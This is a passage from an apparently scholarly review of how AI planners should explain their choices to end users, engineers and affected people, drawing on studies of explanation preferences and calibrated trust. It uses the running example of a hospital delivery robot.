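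Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to an AI system's decisions need a justification, meaning an account of the norms and values behind the system's use. People tend to see such a system as acting for the institution that runs it, so they ask whether its decision was right as well as how it came about. Kolářová and Schmude cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's observation that even when a human makes a decision, people rarely care about the exact thought process but want to know whether the decision is defensible.

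A preference explanation comes closer to this than a process explanation, because it mentions a value that the patient can dispute. Langley's "justified agency" comes closer still, because his agents follow social norms and cite them to explain their actions. But an agent can cite a norm correctly without giving any reason to accept it. The answer "Hospital policy counts a disturbance as two minutes" would satisfy Langley's definition but would not answer the patient's question.

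Kolářová and Schmude want justifications to include several points of view, invite objections and suit the relationship between the institution and the person. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One of their sample justifications gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. A similar notice in the hospital could explain that faster deliveries help patients who need urgent supplies, acknowledge that other patients lose sleep, and name someone who can review the weight.

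A good justification of the policy doesn't prove that the robot followed it, so Kolářová and Schmude want a record to support the justification. If the hospital defends a weight of 2 but the robot used 0.5, a faithful preference explanation would show the difference. Kolářová and Schmude also think that institutions, rather than patients, should be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate.

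They expect justifications to help people accept unfavourable decisions and contest decisions. Both could happen if people accept the well-founded decisions and contest the others. If a justification only made patients complain less, it might simply be persuasive.

### What would count against each hypothesis

A fair test would compare faithful search and preference explanations of the same plan, both in everyday words and about the same length. Otherwise, people who chose the preference explanation might choose it only because it was shorter or simpler.

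| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People's roles determine which kind they want. | Nurses and engineers with the same task choose the preference explanation equally often. |
| Technical knowledge matters more than the job. | Nurses who can program make the same choices as other nurses, and different ones from engineers. |
| The task matters more than the role. | People choose the same kind whether they are approving a route or looking for a fault. |
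| The same person wants each kind at different moments. | A nurse asks for the same kind before approving a route, after a surprise, after a failure and during an audit. |
| Different roles need different levels of description. | Developers find faults as quickly from domain-level explanations as from implementation-level ones. |
| People affected by a decision need a justification. | Patients who also hear the reasons for the weight are no better at recognising which decisions to contest than patients who hear only the comparison of routes. |

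## What do people ask for and choose in studies?

Nobody seems to have tested the audience hypothesis directly by letting end users and builders choose between a search explanation and a preference explanation of the same plan. The oldest evidence similar to such a test is about expert systems, whose users could sometimes see either the program's steps or the reasons behind them.

### Traces and justifications in expert systems

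*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reviewed the first explanation programs, which showed users an edited version of the steps behind a conclusion. Gilbert judged that these traces helped people debug the system's rules but were of limited value to most users. This is an early form of the audience hypothesis, but it was a reviewer's opinion, not an experimental result.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, did run an experiment. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing system, which could provide a trace, a justification or an account of its strategy. To take an invented example, suppose the system concludes that a company should set aside more money for unpaid bills. The explanations might be:

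- trace: "Many invoices are over 90 days old, so the risk of non-payment is high, so the allowance is too small."
- justification: "Customers who haven't paid after 90 days often never pay."
- strategy: "The system checks old invoices first because they cause the largest errors."

The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This fits the half of the hypothesis about end users. Ye and Johnson did not include system builders, so the experiment can't show whether builders would have reacted differently.

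A rule trace, as Darlington describes it, records one consultation, much as a search log records one run of a planner. But the edited traces that users saw contained mainly the steps that supported the conclusion. For the hospital robot, the equivalent would be "store to corridor, corridor to ward", without the lobby route it rejected or the garden it never examined. A justification also differs somewhat from a preference explanation, because it can support a conclusion without comparing it with an alternative. The auditors' reactions are therefore evidence that professionals respond better to reasons from their own field than to a program's steps, but only indirect evidence about planners.

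Experience in the field may also affect which explanations people choose. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, gave a working system to 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals. The juniors made more use of definitions and of general explanations available while they entered information. The seniors more often opened explanations of the system's recommendation and used more explanations of procedure.

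All 146 participants were end users, so a scheme based only on roles would have predicted the same choices from everyone. The seniors' interest in procedure also counts somewhat against the idea that only technical people want to know how something works. But "procedure" here can mean how to assess an insolvent company, which is different from how a program searches.

Cilliers reports, in a student's review of this literature, that novices mostly use justifications and rarely open traces or accounts of strategy. That would support the hypothesis more directly, but it is a second-hand summary. The task can also change how much explanation people want. In an experiment described in *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, 41 users of a financial-planning system used explanations more when they had to solve a problem jointly with the system.

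### Questions about plans

Researchers working on planning agents have started by recording what people ask. Krarup and colleagues, whose replanning method answers questions such as "Why doesn't Tom load the pallet?", first showed 15 people videos of plans in three tasks. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six "what" and five "how".

| What the question was about | Number of questions |
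|---|---|
| Why the plan includes an action at all | 75 |
| Why the agent takes one action and not another at that point | 35 |
| Why the plan leaves an action out | 17 |
| Why one action comes before or after another | 10 |
| Why an action happens at a particular time | 14 |
| Anything else, including all the "how" and "what" questions | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues classed the first five rows, about 90% of the questions, as contrastive. This is good evidence that people who watch a plan ask about particular decisions in it, but weaker evidence that they want preference explanations. If someone asks why a robot goes to a shelf at all, the best answer may be that a later step depends on it, which involves no ranking. The 35 questions that set one action against another, about a fifth of the total, are the clearest requests for a comparison. Even these need a process explanation if the planner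 ran out of time.

The participants also saw videos of finished plans, with nothing to draw their attention to the search. They may have asked only five "how" questions for that reason, or because people don't care how a planner searches.

The statistical test adds little. It compared the results with an equal split of 56 questions of each type, which nobody would have expected. It also treated the questions as independent, although each person asked an average of about 11.

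Krarup and colleagues also mention an industrial project in which a planner controlled drilling. During early development, users mostly asked general questions to check that the planner's model was correct and that they understood it. Once they trusted the model, they asked more about the purpose of particular actions and alternatives to them. Nobody seems to have counted these questions, but the change fits the hypothesis that the same person wants different explanations at different times.

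### Choosing among explanations of a route

In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk the best route for a robot on each of three grid maps and let them choose between explanations. Some explanations only described the robot's moves, such as "We move east at grid 10." Others added that the move led to the shortest route, or to the one that left the robot the most room to change course later.

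Participants chose the explanation that mentioned the shortest route 46% of the time and the same description without that reason 38% of the time. They chose the explanation that mentioned flexibility 48% of the time and the version without it 32% of the time. Participants tended to favour explanations that gave a reason, but not by a wide margin.

Participants chose a full list of moves 57.7% of the time and a shortened list 26.3% of the time. The shortened list included only the moves at which a different choice would have made the route worse, and added that all other decisions led to equivalent routes. In the paper's example, this cuts the list from seven moves to four. When participants could choose between explanations with a single feature and one that combined all three (the shortest route, flexibility and the shortened list), no option got more than 28.7%.

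This is a problem for the argument that end users want comparisons of plans because they can't take in much detail. On a small map, at least, people wanted more detail, even when the extra moves didn't affect the quality of the route. Chen and colleagues expect selection to matter more in larger tasks, and with thousands of moves it surely would. But the full list described the plan, so its popularity doesn't show that people would have liked a long account of the search.

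### When the explanation mentions what matters to the user

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, provide the strongest evidence that end users like preference explanations. They asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket home. The owner usually walks or cycles. Participants ranked five explanations, made up of different combinations of four elements:

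- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but there was money for a ticket;
- a valuing: the bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to its owner;
- a link between steps: SAM had to buy a ticket so that its owner could take the bus;
- a desire: SAM wanted to let its owner catch the bus.

Participants liked the explanation with beliefs and a valuing best. The explanation with all four elements (beliefs, desires, a valuing and a link) and the one with only a valuing came next, with no significant difference between them. The two without a valuing came last. In the statistical model, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by about 2.3 and desires by about 1.7, while including a link reduced them to about a third.

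The link is the most direct answer to "Why did you buy a ticket?", but including it made an explanation less popular. Participants may have found it obvious that a bus passenger needs a ticket, and wanted to know why SAM had chosen the bus. Winikoff and Sidorenko are cautious about this result because only the longest explanation contained a link, and people may have disliked its length. They also found no general preference for short explanations, since the favourite was longer than two of the others.

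The survey compared the valuing with beliefs, desires and links, but not with any account of how SAM had searched for options. Winikoff and Sidorenko recruited participants through lectures at a business school, emails to students at other institutions, and social media. They didn't compare these participants with people who build such assistants, so the survey supports the prediction about end users but doesn't test the one about builders.

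### How people explain plans themselves

People's own explanations also suggest what they find natural. Krarup and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people online, including a carer, a therapist, a data scientist and engineers. Each participant read descriptions of four planning tasks and answered two questions per task about why a restriction made the best plan worse or made the task impossible. The resulting 160 explanations ranged from 7 to 88 words.

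In one task, a driver had to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. With a refrigerated truck, the best route went to the grocer first and took 25 minutes. With an unrefrigerated truck, the driver had to go to the butcher first, which took 35 minutes. Participants often explained that the meat would otherwise spoil. Krarup and colleagues classed this kind of explanation as causal because it gives a reason for the longer route. Only pointing out that the second route was longer would have counted as descriptive. They classed 123 explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive.

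The researchers then removed each detail that a participant had blamed, such as the time limit on the meat, from the planner's model to see whether the difference in quality disappeared. They could do this for 151 of the 160 explanations, and those 151 mentioned 265 details in total. Removing the detail eliminated the difference in 159 cases, reduced it in 58 and had no effect in 48.

In a task about a satellite, people mistakenly blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this while it was busy with something else, so it added no time. A program that imitated such explanations would sound natural but give incorrect reasons.

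Krarup and colleagues saw no notable difference between participants with different backgrounds. If engineers and carers explain plans the same way, that is slight evidence against the idea that they think about plans differently. But 20 participants are too few to rule out a difference, and the question left little room for one because it was about the quality of two plans and participants had no record of a search to refer to.

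### What experts in motion planning say

In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 people with at least a year's experience of motion planning, nearly all of them academics. These experts showed more interest in the planner's method, but not only in that. They were first asked for typical reasons why planners fail or produce unexpected movements, and most of the explanations about the method came from this question. Examples were that the planner had a bad starting path or too little time, or that it had wrongly discarded part of the search tree.

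Next, they asked which explanations would be useful if a planner could generate them. This time, many answers concerned the task, such as an object being too far away or the surroundings too cluttered. Experts also wanted pictures showing where the path they had expected became impossible. Seven of the 29 suggested that an explanation should help them work out what to change.

These experts blamed the algorithm when something went wrong, but often wanted to hear about the task. A simple version of the hypothesis predicts that people who know the algorithms will mostly ask about the algorithm. Blaming the algorithm doesn't necessarily conflict with wanting to hear about the task. An expert whose robot can't reach a cup may be happy to learn that the cup is two centimetres too far away, whichever search method the robot used.

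The experts also commented on an explanation of why a simulated robot preferred one of two paths to a washing-machine handle. The explanation was that the path had a lower cost. They wanted to know the trade-off behind the cost, for example that turning the robot's base had a lower cost than moving it. One expert thought the original explanation would be useful to a new user but trivial to an expert. Another thought an explanation about the planner's bad starting path suited experts better than new users. Both remarks fit the audience hypothesis, but they are experts' guesses about new users, and no new users took part.

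### People with and without a background in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of the hypothesis. The experiment compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method behind the robots in the experiment.

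Participants imagined that they were trapped in a dome on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves but displayed different text. At a point where all three stood still,

- one gave a rationale, to the effect that it couldn't get through the boulders and had to wait patiently for a gap;
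- one stated its action: "I will stand still";
- one displayed five numbers, without any explanation of what they meant.

After seeing each robot succeed once and fail once, participants ranked the three on five qualities and gave their reasons. The table shows each group's rankings. "No clear difference" means that the robots' rankings did not differ significantly in the statistical test.

| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
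|---|---|---|
| How understandable the explanation was | rationale, action, numbers | no clear difference between rationale and action; numbers last |
| Confidence that the robot could do its task | rationale first; no clear difference between action and numbers | no clear difference between rationale and action; numbers last |
| Willingness to give the robot a second chance | rationale first; no clear difference between action and numbers | no clear difference between rationale and action; numbers last |
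| Friendliness | rationale, action, numbers | rationale, action, numbers |
| Intelligence | rationale, numbers, action | no clear difference |

The groups differed most over the numbers. The AI students had about 2.2 times the other group's odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher across all five qualities, and almost nine times the odds on understandability alone. The other group had about twice the AI students' odds of ranking the robot that stated its actions higher. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the rationale.

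The result for the numbers supports a weak version of the hypothesis, in which technical knowledge makes people more interested in a program's internals. But the AI students still put the rationale, the explanation in everyday words, first on every quality, and did so more consistently than the people without an AI background. This contradicts a strong version, which would predict that the AI students prefer the internals.

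But neither robot gave a process explanation, meaning a record of its search. The numbers were Q-values, the learned values of the available actions, which are closer to a raw, unlabelled ranking. The rationale came from a program that imitates how a person might have explained the same move, so it could be plausible without describing what had produced the decision. The experiment compared technical explanations with everyday ones. It did not test a faithful explanation of the search in plain words, which might have done better or worse than either.

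Many AI students valued the numbers because they expected to use them to debug the robot. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." Nobody had asked the students to fix anything, and they had no access to the robot's program. They seem to have imagined that task themselves, so it is hard to tell whether their answers are explained by it or by their training.

The people without an AI background used the robot's statements about its actions differently. They could check that the robot did what it had announced, and they took this as a sign that it was working properly. Neither a process explanation nor a preference explanation would necessarily provide that reassurance. A nurse who sees the hospital robot display "Turning into the corridor" and then do so may have no further questions. The audience hypothesis leaves out this possibility because it assumes that end users want a reason.

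*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports that participants wanted to understand a robot's reasons after it did something unexpected without failing. After a failure, they were more interested in information that would help someone fix it. This again suggests that the same person needs different explanations at different moments.

Ehsan and colleagues could not assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how often they used AI. Students on an AI course are also not the engineers who maintain a particular robot, and an engineer with a broken robot might find labelled Q-values more useful than any rationale.

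### Why a popular explanation may not help

The text on the screen changed participants' opinions of the robots' ability, although it contained no information about that ability. The three robots made the same moves, with the same successes and failures, so participants had no good reason to think one more capable than another. They had to rank the robots without ties, but random choices would not have produced such consistent differences in confidence.

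The numbers had this effect on some people who couldn't read them. A few AI students worked out that the robot took the action with the highest value. Others admitted they didn't understand the numbers but took them as a sign of a mathematical method. One person without an AI background judged the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. Even someone who knew what Q-values were could have learned from them only which action the robot rated highest, not why.

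The rationale had a different advantage, its charm. Some of its lines were jokes, and participants said they felt as if they were talking to a friend. In *Rationalization* (2017), an earlier study of similar robots, one participant felt a connection with the talkative robot because of its personality, while another complained that it "talks too much". Both opinions affect which explanation people choose, even though they aren't about whether it helped them understand the robot.

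People may also like an explanation that gives a reason the agent didn't act on. In the worked example by Chen and colleagues, the robot went east to minimise distance. Going east might also have left it more room to change course, but that wasn't its reason. Participants nevertheless chose the flexibility explanation about as often as the distance one.

Suppose the hospital robot's weight on disturbances is 0.5 by mistake, so it goes through the lobby. It could tell the nurse, "I'm going through the lobby to get your supplies to you as soon as I can!" or "The lobby saves two minutes but disturbs two more patients, and I count each disturbance as half a minute." She might well prefer the first explanation, but only the second would let her notice the mistake.

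## Which explanations improve understanding and trust?

The nurse's choice between two explanations shows only which one she likes better. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups can do. Several experiments have done this with robots, game-playing agents and other assistants. Nobody seems to have compared explaining how a planner searched with explaining why it preferred its plan, so the evidence is mostly about whether one kind of explanation is better than none.

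### Judging whether a plan fits one's priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues provide the best evidence for preference explanations. In their delivery-robot experiment, 99 people judged whether a proposed route suited the priorities they had been assigned. Everyone first saw the route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them, chosen at random, also saw how the robot compared the route with one to three alternatives and why it rejected those alternatives.

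The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 7.1. Converted into probabilities, the study's regression results give these estimates for a typical participant and route:

| Chance of a correct verdict | Robot planned with the participant's priorities | Robot planned with other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 68% | 44% |
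| With explanation | 89% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%. Without the explanation, then, people were no better than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities.

The explanations also raised participants' confidence in their verdicts by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Extra confidence is useful only if it is justified, so Sukkerd and colleagues scored each verdict by its confidence rating, with a minus sign if the verdict was wrong. When the robot had the wrong priorities, the estimated average score was about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

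This comes close to testing calibrated trust, because participants had to accept some routes and reject others. They were not asked how much they trusted the robot.

It also doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. Suppose a nurse considers disturbing one patient as bad as a half-minute delay, and the hospital robot proposes the corridor, which is equivalent to a 6.5-minute trip by her priorities. Once she hears that the lobby is two minutes quicker but disturbs two more patients, she can work out that the lobby is equivalent to 5.5 minutes and reject the corridor, without knowing why the robot rejected the lobby. Some or all of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing good alternatives. A third group that saw the alternatives without the reasons would have settled this.

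The participants had priorities expressed in exact dollar amounts, could use a calculator and had passed a test on applying such priorities. A nurse on a ward has vaguer priorities and less time.

Eifler and Hoffmann ran a much smaller study of their tool for exploring conflicts between goals. Six planning researchers from their own group tried to find a good plan for the two delivery trucks. Each property of a plan was worth one to three points, and participants had up to ten attempts. Only three of them could ask why the current plan lacked a certain property.

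All three participants who could ask questions reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the three who could not, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten attempts. Those who could ask questions also chose fewer impossible combinations of properties. Eifler and Hoffmann warn against concluding much from so few participants, all of whom already knew the method. The tool's answers are partial preference explanations, because they cover only the trade-offs. The study did not measure trust.

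The participants' complaints may be more informative than their scores. Almost all participants began with a combination that no plan could satisfy, and most wanted to ask why, but at the time the tool could only answer questions about an existing plan.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of explanation separately and together. Their 124 participants were mostly students at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted the target before each attack, then saw what the agent did.

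One group then saw reward bars, which chart the agent's expected score for each action, split into six types such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A second group saw saliency maps of the game, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The bars are a preference explanation, while the maps are neither a preference nor a process explanation. The experiment included no process explanation because the agent did not search before acting.

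At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, also scored higher as a group than those who saw no bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

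The bars helped some participants find a fault in the agent. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and attacked its own side, and it had learned to expect penalties for doing so. It no longer acted at random, but it still expected large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's action least accurately and the group with neither predicted it most accurately. Some people who had both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen, while a participant who had neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered.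 No group's predictions improved over the session.

The combined explanation was also slow to use. At every decision point, it added more time than the sum of what the bars and the maps each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea".

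So the same explanation can help people describe an agent but make them worse at predicting what it will do, at least in some situations. Neither version of the study reports whether participants trusted the agent appropriately.

A later experiment supports the case for reward bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined them with a summary of the agent's behaviour. The bars substantially improved people's understanding, whereas saliency maps had added little to similar summaries in an earlier study. But the paper concedes that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task, because they displayed the agent's preferences so directly.

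The same concern applies to Sukkerd's experiment. If the task is to judge a robot's priorities, an explanation of those priorities has an advantage. An engineer trying to find out why the robot stood still for 40 seconds would probably learn little from reward bars or a comparison of routes.

### A faulty robot that explains itself

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested calibrated trust more directly, with both a good robot and a bad one. Participants searched a simulated town with a robot that scouted each building and reported whether it was safe. They then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start again.

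One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Each robot chose its reports by estimating how likely a threat was and what would follow from calling the building safe or dangerous. Besides its verdict, it gave one of the following:

- no explanation;
- the readings of its chemical sensor and camera;
- the readings of both, and of a microphone that might pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera missed a gunman;
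- its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

These explanations mostly concern what the robot believed about a building, so they are neither process nor preference explanations. The two-sensor version was a mixture, because it could also mention part of a trade-off, namely that the gear would protect the person but slow them down a little.

Wang and colleagues analysed data from 202 people. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference. The averages for the faulty robot were:

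| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The two-sensor explanation barely helped. People could tell from it that the camera was unreliable, but they still didn't know what to do when the camera showed nothing. The microphone readings and confidence levels gave them a way to decide.

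People could have made better decisions simply by following the robot more often, since it was usually right. The averages suggest that they also became better at spotting its mistakes. In a companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. A correct decision either follows a correct report or overrules a wrong one. If b is the share of wrong reports that people overruled, then

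correct decisions − decisions that followed the robot = 16.7% × (2b − 1).

Without an explanation, the left side is −2.3 percentage points, so b is about 43%. With confidence levels, it is 7.3 points, so b is about 72%. The same arithmetic gives the share of correct reports that people followed as about 78% without an explanation and 96% with confidence levels. These figures are rough because teams that failed had to search the same buildings again. They still suggest that people's reliance was better calibrated with confidence levels, since they relied on the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

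In the questionnaire, however, people who heard confidence levels trusted the faulty robot's ability almost as much as the perfect robot's, with ratings of 6.15 and 6.18. Without explanations, the ratings were 4.31 and 6.39. Taken alone, these ratings would suggest that the explanations kept people from noticing the fault. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That is plausible, since a robot that misses gunmen can still be a good partner if it reports low confidence. The "ability" ratings may therefore reflect the robot and its warnings together.

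The figures for felt understanding are harder to defend. A confidence level does not explain how the robot works, and people who heard one could not have known that the camera was broken. Yet they reported understanding the robot's decision-making far better than people who heard no explanation did. Wang and colleagues call this "concerning" and acknowledge that they never tested what people had understood.

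The experiment has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version disappointed them. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If those people had struggled more than the rest, excluding them would make the explanations look better than they were. But the exclusions can't account for the whole effect. The analysis included 19 of the 25 people assigned to the faulty robot with confidence levels. Even if the other six had failed every mission, the group's success rate would have been about 74%, well above 52%.

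### Explanations that always support the answer

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also included wrong advice but found no such benefit. Their 286 participants answered questions about short texts with help from a virtual assistant, which was not a planner. It was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Participants received either no explanation or one of seven kinds, including similar past cases, a flow chart, probabilities for each answer, and a counterfactual. The counterfactual named the second most likely answer and described what would have to change to make it the most likely.

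No kind of explanation significantly changed how many questions people got right, how often they accepted good or bad suggestions, or how much they reported trusting the assistant. The kind of explanation did change how explainable people thought the assistant was. On a scale from 30 to 210, their ratings averaged 177 with counterfactuals, 158 with no explanation and 145 with probabilities.

Like preference explanations, counterfactuals mention an alternative, but none of the seven kinds of explanation described a search or a ranking of plans. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect modest effects.

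Silva's and Wang's experiments also differed in how much the explanations warned people of mistakes, which may matter more than the format. Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and made them support the assistant's answer even when it was wrong, so participants had little in the explanation to warn them. Wang's faulty robot sounded less confident when its sensors disagreed, which was often when it was mistaken. An explanation can calibrate trust only if it tends to differ when the decision is bad.

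Many preference explanations would fail this requirement. "The corridor disturbs fewer patients than the lobby" is true whether the corridor is the best route or the second-worst. The explanation needs to compare the chosen plan with a strong alternative, because a comparison with a weak one can support almost any choice.

Silva and colleagues also found that people who thought the assistant was more explainable trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56), but their answers were barely more accurate (0.15). A designer who aimed for high explainability ratings could expect high trust ratings too, but not much improvement in people's decisions.

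### When a full explanation does worse than none

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether a narrower question produces a better answer. Suppose Jo, the academic who wanted coffee, fetches his staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six factors, including his wish for kitchen coffee, Ann's absence from her office and his preference for the kitchen over the shop. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two: he had his card with him, and he preferred to use it. The program leaves out whatever the two options have in common.

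Winikoff randomly assigned people to receive full answers, contrastive answers or no explanation. Participants read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people. Both kinds of answer mix beliefs, goals and valuings, so they are only partly preference explanations.

On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 to 3.7 with contrastive answers, 3.3 to 3.5 with no explanation and 3.0 to 3.2 with full answers. Contrastive answers produced significantly more trust than full answers for both systems. Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the experiment does not show that explanations increased trust.

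In two of the six situations, people who received full answers were significantly less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full answers were too long or too complex. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because they already knew the information in the explanations.

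Contrastive answers made people feel they understood the system better in only one situation (p = 0.04). If there were no real effect, six independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result about 26% of the time. Nobody tested what participants actually understood.

The experiment measured how much people trusted the systems but did not test whether that trust was calibrated. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was always better. A full answer that makes people doubt a good decision might also make them doubt a bad one, which would be useful. To test this, Winikoff would have needed a pancake-making robot that sometimes made bad decisions.

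The trust ratings were not very reliable. Winikoff asked one question about trust after each situation and a longer set of questions after each system. He excluded 27 of 131 otherwise valid participants because their two sets of answers were too inconsistent with each other.

Contrastive answers also had a weakness. In one situation, the program explained why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The contrastive answer didn't mention that the pancake had to be ready, because that was true in either case. Participants preferred the full answer, probably because few of them had expected the robot to toss the pancake. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil, the alternative they want the answer to address.

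People who supervise real equipment may have a clearer foil in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports a four-participant study of a ship's collision-avoidance planner, whose preference explanations compared the proposed manoeuvre with the original route or another manoeuvre. The comparison helped one participant decide to accept a manoeuvre, and another thought such explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. These comments are encouraging and come from a suitable audience, but helping people accept a manoeuvre is useful only if the manoeuvre is safe.

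### How each kind can earn trust it doesn't deserve

A process explanation can impress people simply by reporting a lot of searching. Suppose the robot reports that it examined 40,000 partial routes before choosing one. A planner with a better heuristic might have found the same route after examining 400. The number also doesn't show whether the search covered the best route or whether the costs on the map were right.

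The evidence that people are misled in this way is indirect, because it comes from studies that didn't show participants a search trace. Some participants in the experiment by Ehsan and colleagues took unreadable numbers as a sign of intelligence, and participants in Wang's study felt they understood a robot that had given them only a percentage.

A long trace may also put people off. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared shorter and longer explanations of a meeting schedule that several agents had worked out together. In one group, 64.1% found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and this preference grew with the difference in length. Participants judged only which explanation seemed easier, so the study doesn't show which one they understood better.

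Even a carefully read trace can inspire misplaced trust. If the weight on disturbances is mistakenly set to 0.5, the trace will still show A* working correctly. An engineer could rightly conclude that the search was sound, and the robot would keep taking the lobby and disturbing three patients on every trip.

Preference explanations risk giving an appealing reason for a plan that came from a poor search. "I chose the corridor to let more patients rest" sounds considerate and may accurately describe how the corridor compared with the lobby, but the listener learns nothing about routes the planner never examined.

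### A true comparison and a missed route

Sukkerd's robot sometimes had the wrong priorities and Wang's had a bad camera, but neither experiment included a robot whose search had missed a better plan. We can use the hospital robot to illustrate what would happen in that case.

Suppose the hospital opens a footbridge, B. The robot needs four minutes to get from the store to the bridge and three more to reach the ward, and it disturbs nobody on the way. With the usual weight of 2, this route scores 7, which is better than the corridor's 8. But a technician has limited the planner to examining three places, including the store, to save computing time.

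| Step | Place examined | List afterwards, with f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store (S) | L 6, C 6, B 7, G 9 |
| 2 | Lobby (L) | C 6, B 7, G 9, W 10 |
| 3 | Corridor (C) | B 7, W 8, G 9 |

The planner has reached its limit, so it returns the best complete route it has found, the corridor. A nurse asks why the robot didn't go through the lobby. It answers, "The lobby is two minutes quicker but disturbs two more patients, and the hospital counts each disturbance as two minutes." If she asks about the garden, the robot can tell her that it costs 9. Both answers are true, and both give her a good reason to approve the corridor, even though it is only the second-best route.

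The range of weights calculated from only the three old routes, 1 to 3, would mislead her further by making the choice of the corridor look safe. With the bridge included, no weight makes the corridor the best route, because it beats the lobby only if the weight is more than 1 and beats the bridge only if the weight is less than 1.

The process explanation reveals the problem:

"I stopped because I had reached my limit of three places. The best route I had found costs 8. I had not examined the bridge, and a route that way could cost as little as 7."

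The nurse learns from this that the search stopped early and might have missed a better plan. The estimate doesn't prove that the bridge is better, since the heuristic ignores patients, but she can ask the robot to search again without the limit.

The process explanation has to include why the planner stopped and what it left unexamined. "I looked at the lobby and the corridor, and the corridor was better" is also a true account of the search, but it omits the bridge, as the comparison with the lobby does.

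A preference explanation could also reveal the better route if the nurse asked, "Why not the bridge?", but she may not know about the bridge if it opened last week.

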